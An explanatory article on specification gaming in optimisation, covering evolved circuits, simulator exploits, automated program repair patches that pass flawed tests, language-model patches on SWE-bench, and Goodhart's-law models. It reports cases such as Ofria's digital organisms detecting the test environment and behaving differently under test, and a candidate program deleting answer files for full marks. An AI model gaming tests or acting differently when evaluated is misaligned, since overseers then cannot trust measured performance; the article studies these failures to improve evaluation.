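Transistors of the same model differ a great deal. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, whose current gain (the factor by which it multiplies a small current) is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with only two external resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The standard design works with any gain above a minimum but needs about four times as many external components.

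The size of the effect varies between technologies. Oscillators evolved on FPGAs also change frequency from chip to chip, but *Evolution in Materio* describes one whose frequency changed only slightly. Even on Layzell's board, swapping transistors affected the NOT gate and the oscillators very differently. A NOT gate needs only two clearly separated output voltages, whereas in an oscillator without a clock or a timing capacitor, small physical differences directly cause frequency errors.

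Bird and Layzell never worked out exactly how their oscillators kept time. They probed a typical one and ruled out beat frequencies, which are slow rhythms produced by two fast oscillations with slightly different frequencies. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected the board to have, but the simulated versions didn't oscillate. They thought the programmable switches almost certainly played an important part, but they could probe only the connections to the switches, not the circuitry inside.

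### One change at a time

The experimenters discovered most of these dependencies by changing one thing and watching the output, without first having to understand the circuit. A designer trying to exclude the same features in advance would have had to list some very unusual ones.

| Feature the circuit used | What revealed it | What the designer would have had to list |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from PCs | checking the output on an oscilloscope | radio sources in range, and every track that could act as an aerial |
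| Oscilloscope | unplugging it | the electrical path through each attached instrument |
| Undisturbed power supply | disconnecting a soldering iron | appliances whose switching could disturb the supply |
| Order of the switches | loading the circuit in another order | the loading sequence and any charge it leaves behind |
| Particular transistors | swapping them | the measured properties of each one, as well as its model number |

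Layzell anticipated mains hum, and the 60 Hz floor excluded it, but that rule covered only one known signal at one frequency. Bird and Layzell see the search's freedom to use anything in its surroundings as a way to evolve new kinds of sensor.

Whitley and colleagues report that earlier evolved circuits had also come to depend on humidity and the proximity of FM radio stations. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolvable systems, told Salon that researchers in some experiments had mistakenly powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often disabled many of the most promising circuits. Lohn gave no figures, so his account is weaker evidence than Layzell's tests. But the researchers discovered the dependence in the same way, by changing the wire.

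Timing matters in a test of this kind. Disconnecting the soldering iron while the oscillator was running stopped it, but the circuit still oscillated when it was loaded with the iron already off. An experimenter who tried only the first test might have thought that the iron had to stay on, while trying only the second would have led them to call the circuit insensitive to the iron.

The result also applies only to the circuit under test. Layzell later evolved a NOT gate with ten transistors available, and the best circuit used eight of them. Unplugging any one of the eight made that circuit fail. He then removed each transistor in turn and rescored all 50 circuits in the final population. Whichever transistor was missing, at least one circuit still reached more than 75% of the maximum score.

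## What do searches exploit in simulators, test suites and data?

A search that runs entirely in software evaluates candidates using a simulator or a set of tests, along with whatever data the candidates receive. Its solutions can't depend on physical surroundings like radio signals or a soldering iron. People write or choose everything in this setting, but they still leave in incidental features, such as a rounding error or the order of a list.

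Many of the best-known cases come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. Most such stories had spread only by word of mouth, because researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked.

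The collection is good evidence that these failures recur, because it draws on the work of more than 50 researchers, in separate groups using different software, from the 1990s onwards. It doesn't show how often the failures occur, because nobody counted the searches that ended without a surprise, and researchers with a good story had more reason to contribute. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners next, though a survey would still rely on people's own reports of being surprised.

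Some of the odd solutions in the collection were also more robust than the conventional ones. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning worked better at high motor speeds, where the textbook design, which steers with small corrections, could not adjust quickly enough. The spinning robots also coped better with hardware differences between robots.

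### Errors in simulated physics

Karl Sims evolved some of his simulated creatures to swim. His simulator at first used the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and holds speed and force at their starting values during each step. The method worked well for typical movements, but its errors built up when a body part moved fast.

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how strongly the error depends on speed. Its true energy never changes, but the Euler method multiplies the energy at each step by

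1 + (*ω*Δ*t*)²

where *ω* is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δ*t* is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight oscillating at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in a simulated second. At 10 radians per second, its energy grows to 2.7 times the starting value in the same period.

Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly. Errors in the simulator gave them energy that their muscles had not supplied, so they swam at unrealistic speeds. When he evolved creatures to jump, some knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he patched the faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

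Sims warned in a 1994 paper that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures" (quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming). A handful of cases doesn't show that this is inevitable, but others met similar trouble. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, a review of attempts to reproduce Sims's work on ordinary PCs, points out deficiencies in ready-made physics software.

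Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots with bodies made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these would be more stable.

The search produced robots with only a few cells. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre in a time step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 centimetre in a step ten times as long. During a long step, the robots' lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which again added energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

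Sims had fixed the accuracy of his simulator in advance, whereas Cheney's robots could change how accurately they were evaluated by changing shape. Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, changed how the time step was calculated and added damping where a body touched the ground.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program.

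The fault was in the simulator's arithmetic. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does. Some candidates braked so violently that the calculated force was too large to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot, so a recorded force of zero earned a perfect score. Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs in software.

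A simulator with no arithmetic errors can also fail if the search takes it outside the range where its equations hold. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search minimised the model's predicted energy. The lowest-energy result had all the atoms at the same point in space.

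No physicist would have tried that arrangement, so nobody had needed the model to rule it out. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

People can use a program for years without finding such faults. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the old Atari game Q*bert. It finished the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to advance and kept awarding points. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers didn't know about the bug, but they had worked on a different version.

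Some of Sims's creatures earned their ground speed by toppling over. A toppling tower moves its centre sideways by roughly half its height, so growing taller was enough to raise the score. A real tower would fall in the same way, so Sims did not need to correct the physics, as he did for his swimmers. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

Two other searches in the collection also produced useless solutions that scored well on the stated measure. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that scored twice as well as the best solutions from an earlier method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer searched for arrangements of underground rock that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions, scoring them by a standard criterion from geology. The high-scoring arrangements were chaotic piles of many-sided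 rocks, which an expert rejected at a glance. In both searches, nobody had written down a restriction because it was so obvious to specialists.

### Tests that a wrong program can pass

Programmers rely on unwritten restrictions too. In automated program repair, a user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and the repair tool looks for a change that makes the program pass them. GenProg, a well-known repair tool, does this by evolutionary search, as Smith, Barr and colleagues describe in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* It first identifies the statements that run during the failing tests. It makes random candidate patches by deleting code there or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program, then scores each patch by a weighted count of the tests it passes. It recombines and mutates the better patches until one passes every test or time runs out.

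MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A correct test would also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, a requirement that few human programmers would need stated.

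In another repair project, one candidate program deleted the files of correct answers, which gave every candidate full marks. The experimenters noticed that many perfect solutions had appeared at once and read the programs, which were clearly still broken.

A third group limited the processor time each candidate could use, to stop candidates from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. The sorting and sleeping cases come from Weimer's conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all these projects.

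A candidate's opponents can also serve as its test. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, opened with a move extremely far from the centre. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won many games this way, but the trick presumably would not have helped against a program that stored only the occupied squares.

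### Patterns in the data

The poison-avoiding networks, which relied on food and poison always alternating, came from an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned when it learns something new. Each network encountered the same objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. Each generation, the experimenters changed which objects were edible, so a network could not inherit this information and would have to learn it during its lifetime.

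Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the object in front of them. They used only the result of the previous encounter, refusing the next object after food and eating it after poison.

Charles Ofria's experiment went wrong in a less usual way, because his test removed the candidates that performed well. He studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, adapt to a high mutation rate. Organisms could also evolve to perform certain computing tasks, and the system ran those that did faster, so they copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to exclude this kind of improvement to study tolerance of mutations separately. After each mutation, his system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

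The organisms' copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they showed no improvement in the test and passed. In the normal environment, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

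He first changed the test so that its inputs followed the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the profitable tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing no faster than its parent in the test, and those that passed then copied themselves faster.

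Repeating the test would have caught many of these organisms, but not all. An organism that performs the task one time in ten, and fails the test only when it does, would pass all of ten independent tests about 35% of the time. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This removed the separate test environment in which an organism could behave differently.

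### Counting the patches that fit only their tests

In program repair, unlike in the anecdotes, the number of attempts is known. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. Two groups published closer examinations of GenProg's patches in 2015.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches that GenProg's developers had reported. They also took patches from RSRepair, which tries random changes without breeding them, and AE, which uses no randomness. They applied each patch, reran the original tests and compared the program's output with the correct output. They call a patch plausible if it gives the right output on every test, and correct if it removes the defect.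 For every plausible patch that they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the remaining defect.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion or early exit | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg's count of fixed bugs therefore fell from 55 to 2. Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 "bugs" as deliberate changes to what the software did, but that doesn't justify the patches, which also had to pass the tests.

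The 304 implausible GenProg patches each failed at least one of the tests that had supposedly accepted them. Most were accepted because of flaws in the test code for two programs. For libtiff, which handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success, and did not check the image it produced. This let through 137 implausible patches.

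The control script for the tests of the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP. GenProg's test code ran this script on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that damaged the language could also damage the program checking it. If the script crashed, the part of the exit code that GenProg inspected was still 0, and GenProg recorded a pass. Such faults helped another 138 implausible patches pass. These are evaluator exploits in software that other researchers had already used and cited.

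The other 105 incorrect patches gave the right output on every test. Usually one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature. In several programs a safety check sometimes went off when it shouldn't, and no test contained a case in which it should. The patches removed the check. One such patch to libtiff reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely. A patch to gzip, which compresses files, left it unable to decompress any non-empty file.

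Some patches deleted code that gave a variable its starting value, so the program read whatever was in memory. If that value suited the tests, the patch passed, but Qi and colleagues warn that another environment could supply a different value and make it fail. They give a patch by AE as an example. This patch resembles Layzell's oscillator, which may have needed a charge that an earlier step left on the board.

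Because deletion explained so many results, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg, which uses evolutionary search. Judging the tools by the number of tests passed would have ranked Kali at least as high as GenProg.

They then corrected the test code, added the new tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It returned 13 new patches for two defects, all plausible but incorrect. When they added tests to expose those as well, GenProg returned no patches, correct or incorrect.

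Qi and colleagues suggest that the correct patches may have been outside the range of changes that GenProg could make. They add that most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no better than none and selection had almost no basis for choosing between candidates. RSRepair got similar results without any breeding. These failures may therefore come less from evolution than from trying many changes and accepting whichever one passes the tests.

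The researchers in that study judged correctness partly by reading each patch, although they found that the developers' own fixes generally agreed with their judgments. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes judging patches by reading them as one of two common approaches. The other, which Smith and colleagues used, is to run the patched program on an independent set of tests.

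Researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs, all written by students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the program KLEE generated most of the other by analysing a model solution. The researchers let the repair tool use one set and held back the other to test its repairs.

GenProg produced a patch for 466 of 778 faulty programs when it used the instructor's tests. The median patch passed all of those tests but only 75% of the held-out generated tests. Patches were worse when the researchers gave GenProg fewer tests, and much worse when they used the generated tests for the repair and held out the instructor's. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, often made programs worse if they already passed most of their tests.

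In one of their examples, a student had written a function to return the middle of three numbers. It passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. Using the generated tests, GenProg produced a patch that included a rule to return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier check has already given an answer.

| Input with a smaller second number | Use of the test | Correct answer | Answer after the patch |
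|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | repair | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 8 | held out | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 2, 6 | held out | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | held out | 6 | 2 |

Only one of the repair tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the right answer. The patched function passed all six repair tests but only five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six before the patch. The patch was specific to the six repair inputs.

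The six programs are tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, because each needed two thorough sets of tests. Smith and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to large software. They also found that students, too, fitted their code too closely to the tests when fixing it.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call GenProg an existence proof that a program could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. A few correct patches are enough to support that claim, but not the original figure of 55. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues found that later tools, which analyze the program's meaning instead of using evolution, also produced some patches that fitted only their tests.

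### Repairs written by language models

Many recent repair tools use a language model to write the patch. Researchers often compare them on SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported problems from real software projects. A patch counts as a solution if it passes a selection of the developers' tests. These tools don't have to use evolutionary search, but they face the same difficulty when the tests are incomplete.

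*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traces some false successes to the choice of tests. SWE-bench's checking procedure ran only the test files that the developers had modified when they fixed the problem, so a patch could break behaviour covered by other test files and still count as a solution. The study also introduces PatchDiff, a method that generates tests on which a model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. Reviewers can use these differences to find possible errors, though two correct programs can also differ in ways that don't matter.

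The known error rates are much lower than GenProg's. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. It also cites a manual check of 251 patches from an early system based on GPT-4, 12.75% of which passed the tests despite being wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) states that such patches inflated the reported success rates by an average of 6.2 percentage points. That figure and the 7.8% may come from the same study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

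By comparison, 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were incorrect. Part of the gap is probably due to better patches, because a language model can write code that GenProg could never produce by copying and deleting. But the programs, tests and methods of judging correctness all differ, so the numbers can't measure the improvement.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined two language models on Python projects and found that letting them revise patches after seeing test results solved some additional problems. It also increased the number of patches that passed the tests without solving the problem.

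## Why does selection favour solutions tied to their setting?

A simple model of selection predicts that real and false success will often rise together, as they did when language models revised their patches. It splits a candidate's score into two parts:

score = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the candidate's average score across the settings in which the designer expects to use it, and *h* is its score in the evaluation setting minus that average. If nobody will run a motor near the finished five-switch board, the string 01011 has a *g* of 5 and an *h* of 3, while 11110 has a *g* of 8 and an *h* of 0. Both total 8, and selection depends only on the total, so the program could not favour 11110 over 01011.

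Unlike noise, *h* doesn't average out over repeated measurements in the same setting. It distorts selection only if it differs between candidates. A faulty meter that added one point to every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

The part that carries over to other settings isn't always what the designer wanted. Sims's toppling towers would cover ground in any setting with gravity, so their speed is part of *g*. In this form, the model describes location-specific solutions and faults specific to one evaluator. For the model to apply to a misspecified measure, *g* must instead stand for what the designer wants and *h* for the error in measuring it.

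### How much of a high score carries over

Suppose that *g* and *h* vary independently among random candidates, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so their total has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.

The next step is to find how far the best of *n* candidates stands above the average. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an integral that for the highest value reduces to

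*n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

where φ is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. The power *n* − 1 is there because all the other candidates must score lower. The integral has no simple solution, but a table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.249 for 50 candidates. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) offer the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates.

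Multiplying by 1.414 gives the winner's average score, which is 3.18 for the best of 50 and 4.58 for the best of 1,000. Because *g* and *h* have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given total on average, so 1.59 of the first score carries over and 2.29 of the second.

With unequal variances the split changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal quantities. With both means at zero, it is

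expected *g* = score × Var(*g*) / (Var(*g*) + Var(*h*))

If *h* varied three times as much as *g*, only a quarter of a high score would carry over.

Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 50 therefore raises both the winner's real quality and the shortfall by 0.70. A designer who cares only about *g* should keep searching, but anyone who believes the score will be more disappointed after the longer search. Discounting the score corrects the designer's expectations, but if every candidate gets the same discount, the ranking doesn't change and the same candidate still wins.

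Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when all the options are equally good. The encyclopaedia entry *Optimizer's curse* gives an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler with three options, each worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to an average disappointment of 0.85.

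Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a closely related model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each cycle the model wrote four new versions. A program scored them on a fixed set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. A small fixed set of questions works like an evaluation setting, since a wording that happens to suit those questions has a high *h*. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used in selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on those 600 when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

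Hu and Tang also checked how much of the winner's measured lead over its rivals was real. In the model, the real lead equals the measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation that is real, which is known in animal and plant breeding as the breeder's equation. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal version of the model missed the observed share by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%. Because Hu and Tang took the model's inputs from the same data, this is a check on the form of the equation and not a forecast.

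Their results for GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models, only partly fit the prediction about search size. On a task of sorting questions by type, with 16 test questions, 1,000 evaluations raised GEPA's own score by 38.8 points and its real accuracy by 19.2. After 2,250 evaluations, the overstatement had grown from about 20 points to 26.5, as expected, but the real gain was 18.5 points, so *g* hadn't improved further. These are averages of five runs, too few to distinguish a small real gain from none.

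### Averaging over several settings

If the designer scores every candidate in ten settings and takes the average, *g* stays the same while the ten values of *h* partly cancel. If those values are independent, their average has a variance of 0.1. The total variance is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 1.049, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores 3.24 × 1.049 = 3.40. The share due to *h* is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, so the shortfall is 0.31. The winner's real quality rises to 3.09.

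Testing each candidate in ten settings also takes ten times as many measurements. With 1,000 measurements, the designer could test only 100 candidates this way. By the same calculation, the winner of those 100 has a *g* of 2.39, slightly better than the 2.29 for the winner of 1,000 candidates tested in one setting, and its shortfall is only 0.24.

These figures assume that the ten values of *h* are independent. Suppose half the variance of *h* comes from something present in all ten settings but absent in use, such as a particular power supply. Averaging doesn't reduce that half but cuts the other half to a tenth, so the variance of the averaged *h* is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The total variance is then 1.55, the standard deviation is 1.245, and the winner scores 4.04. Of that score, 0.55/1.55, or 35%, is due to *h*, so the shortfall is 1.43.

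| Candidates | Settings | Variance of averaged *h* | Winner's score | Carries over | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 10, independent | 0.1 | 3.40 | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 10, half of *h* shared | 0.55 | 4.04 | 2.60 | 1.43 |

Adding more settings of the same kind hardly helps in the last case, because they would all have the same power supply. Even with an unlimited number of them, the shortfall would stay at about 1.32. One measurement on a different supply would give the designer an unbiased estimate of *g*, if *h* on the new supply is unrelated to the *h* that the search selected. The new supply would be a *held-out setting*, a condition that the designer keeps out of the search and uses only to check the result.

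### Rare, enormous values of *h*

On a bell curve, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A high score therefore usually contains a good deal of both *g* and *h*. A total of 8 is about nine million times more likely to consist of a *g* of 4 and an *h* of 4 than of a *g* of 0 and an *h* of 8.

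A software fault can break this pattern, as the overflow did in Feldt's search for aircraft brakes. Suppose one random candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault that records a perfect score, regardless of its other qualities. All other candidates behave as in the single-setting example.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Winner's average *g* without the fault | Winner's average *g* with the fault |
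|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Once a candidate triggers the fault, the search selects it, and its *g* is that of a random candidate, which averages zero. The last column is the third column multiplied by the chance that no candidate has triggered the fault. As the search tries more candidates, the average *g* of the selected one rises at first and then falls toward zero. A designer who inspected 1,000 random candidates beforehand would have a 90% chance of seeing no sign of the problem.

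Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They treat *g* as the true value of a candidate and *h* as the error in measuring it. Optimisation, in this part of their work, means picking at random among the candidates that score at least *t*, and then raising *t* without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that huge values are rare but not vanishingly rare, then

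expected *g*, given that *g* + *h* ≥ *t*, tends to the average *g* of all candidates

In the limit, the strongest possible selection does no better than picking a candidate at random. The proof needs several assumptions:

- *g* and *h* are independent, and *g* has a finite mean.
- *h* is subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them alone almost certainly accounts for it.
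- The chance of a *g* above *t* shrinks faster than the chance of an *h* above *t*, by more than a factor of *t*. In symbols, *t*ᵖ P(*g* > *t*) / P(*h* > *t*) tends to zero for some *p* greater than 1.

The opposite holds when the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential curve, as it does for normal errors. If *g* has a finite mean but no upper limit, and is still independent of *h*, its expected value grows without limit as *t* rises.

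The software fault can't raise a score above the maximum, so the theorem on heavy tails doesn't strictly apply to it. Kwa and colleagues accept a looser reading, in which an error counts as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs trained to predict how people will rate a language model's answers. The ratings looked mostly light-tailed, though one test with random text was ambiguous. They could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and sampling is likely to miss rare faults.

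These results make part of Goodhart's law precise. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. The normal version of *g* + *h* is an example of the regressional mechanism, in which measure and goal are imperfectly correlated. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held, as when Punch's search put every carbon atom at the same point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

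The hardest assumption to defend is that errors are independent of quality. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a less formal essay on the heavy-tail result, Drake Thomas concedes that real errors will depend on quality. A reviewer of the essay objects that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, which isn't like adding random noise.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. When *g* and *h* are jointly normal with a covariance of *c*, the share of a high score that carries over becomes

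(Var(*g*) + *c*) / (Var(*g*) + Var(*h*) + 2*c*)

Their result covers cases where *g* varies more than *h*, which keeps the share positive. In other cases the share can be negative. Let *g* have a variance of 1, *h* a variance of 4, and *c* be −1.5, so that candidates good at exploiting the setting tend to be bad at the task. The total still has a variance of 2, and the best of 1,000 candidates still scores 4.58. The share is −0.5/2, or −¼, so the winner's *g* averages −1.15. The winner is therefore worse at the task, on average, than a random candidate, even though the example has no heavy tail or fault.

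Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors coincide with low true values. As the threshold rises, the expected true value falls to zero, its minimum.

Experimental evidence suggests that independent normal errors are only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues let one reward model stand in for human judgement and optimised for the score of a second model that imitated it. The true score, given by the first model, rose at first and later fell. Independent normal errors would have kept it rising, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in other reward models, suspect that the errors in such experiments depend on the true value.

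### Small steps

The model so far draws thousands of unrelated candidates and keeps the best, whereas an evolutionary search mostly tests altered copies of earlier winners.

Small steps don't remove the problem by themselves. If mutations change *g* and *h* by independent amounts of similar size, about half the gain from each successful mutation comes from *h*. Offspring inherit both changes, so after many generations about half the total gain still depends on the setting.

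*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyses simple searches with random errors in the score. When such a search accepts a candidate whose score is too high by chance, a candidate whose true score is that high is only a few mutations away, and the search can go on to find it. This works because offspring don't inherit a lucky measurement. But the offspring of a circuit that drains its current through an oscilloscope will usually inherit the connection, and selection doesn't favour replacing it.

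The instruction-rewriting experiments fall between these extremes. When the current instruction had already won on the same 16 questions, the measured improvement of new winners exceeded their true improvement by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh questions. Hu and Tang suggest that an instruction that wins by luck leaves a high score for its successors to beat, though they did not isolate the cause.

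The balance between *g* and *h* can also shift during a search. Once a design is good, most mutations make it worse. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that lowers real performance by *e*, measured with normally distributed error of standard deviation *e*. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53*e*, so the search records an average gain of about 0.5*e* even though the design got worse. In their runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first cycle were real improvements.

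An incidental feature can influence evolution only if the search can reach it. Thompson's mutation rate shows how restrictive this is. An average of 2.7 mutations per 1,800-bit string gave each bit a 0.0015 chance of flipping. With 50 strings per generation, a particular single flip occurs about once in 13 generations. If a feature improves fitness only after two particular bits flip together, the wait is about 9,000 generations, longer than his run. For three bits, it is nearly six million. Crossover can shorten the wait, but only if the separate flips are already present in the population.

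A complicated dependence on the setting will therefore usually evolve only if a partial version already improves the score. An amplifier that picks up a faint radio signal can score a little, and its offspring can improve on it. A feature that gives no benefit until ten parts are in place is very unlikely to evolve, however large the eventual benefit. The exception is an exploit so common among random candidates that the search can find it without intermediate steps, which may explain how Feldt's search found the overflow almost at once.

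The same restriction applies to the real solution, so a designer may add a reward for something that usually accompanies early progress. This can help the search reach the goal, but candidates that will never get there can earn the reward too. The amplitude reward behind the evolved radio had both effects. One experiment can't show how often such rewards mislead a search, but it is a reason to check beforehand what else could earn them.

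### Are exploits easier to find than real solutions?

Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is "often functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. They support this only with cases.

Every candidate that scores well in all settings also scores well in the evaluation setting, so at least as many candidates must succeed there as succeed everywhere. This part of the argument is logical, but the ratio between the two groups depends on the board. It was four to one on the five-switch board, while on another board all four strings might have been general.

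An exploit may also need fewer parts than the intended solution. Sims's towers needed no coordinated movement, and the networks that relied on alternating food needed no memory of individual foods.

Lehman and colleagues describe another case that gives some support. In the video game NERO, players train evolving robots. Players built walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's software. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls. The search could therefore find the intended solution, but it had settled on the exploit first.

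In another of their cases, by contrast, the search mostly did not exploit the flaw in its measure. Before Krcah measured jumps from the lowest block, he scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, so a tall, motionless tower could score well. The search occasionally produced a tower, but it mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. A collection of surprising results will include few searches like this, which mostly worked as intended.

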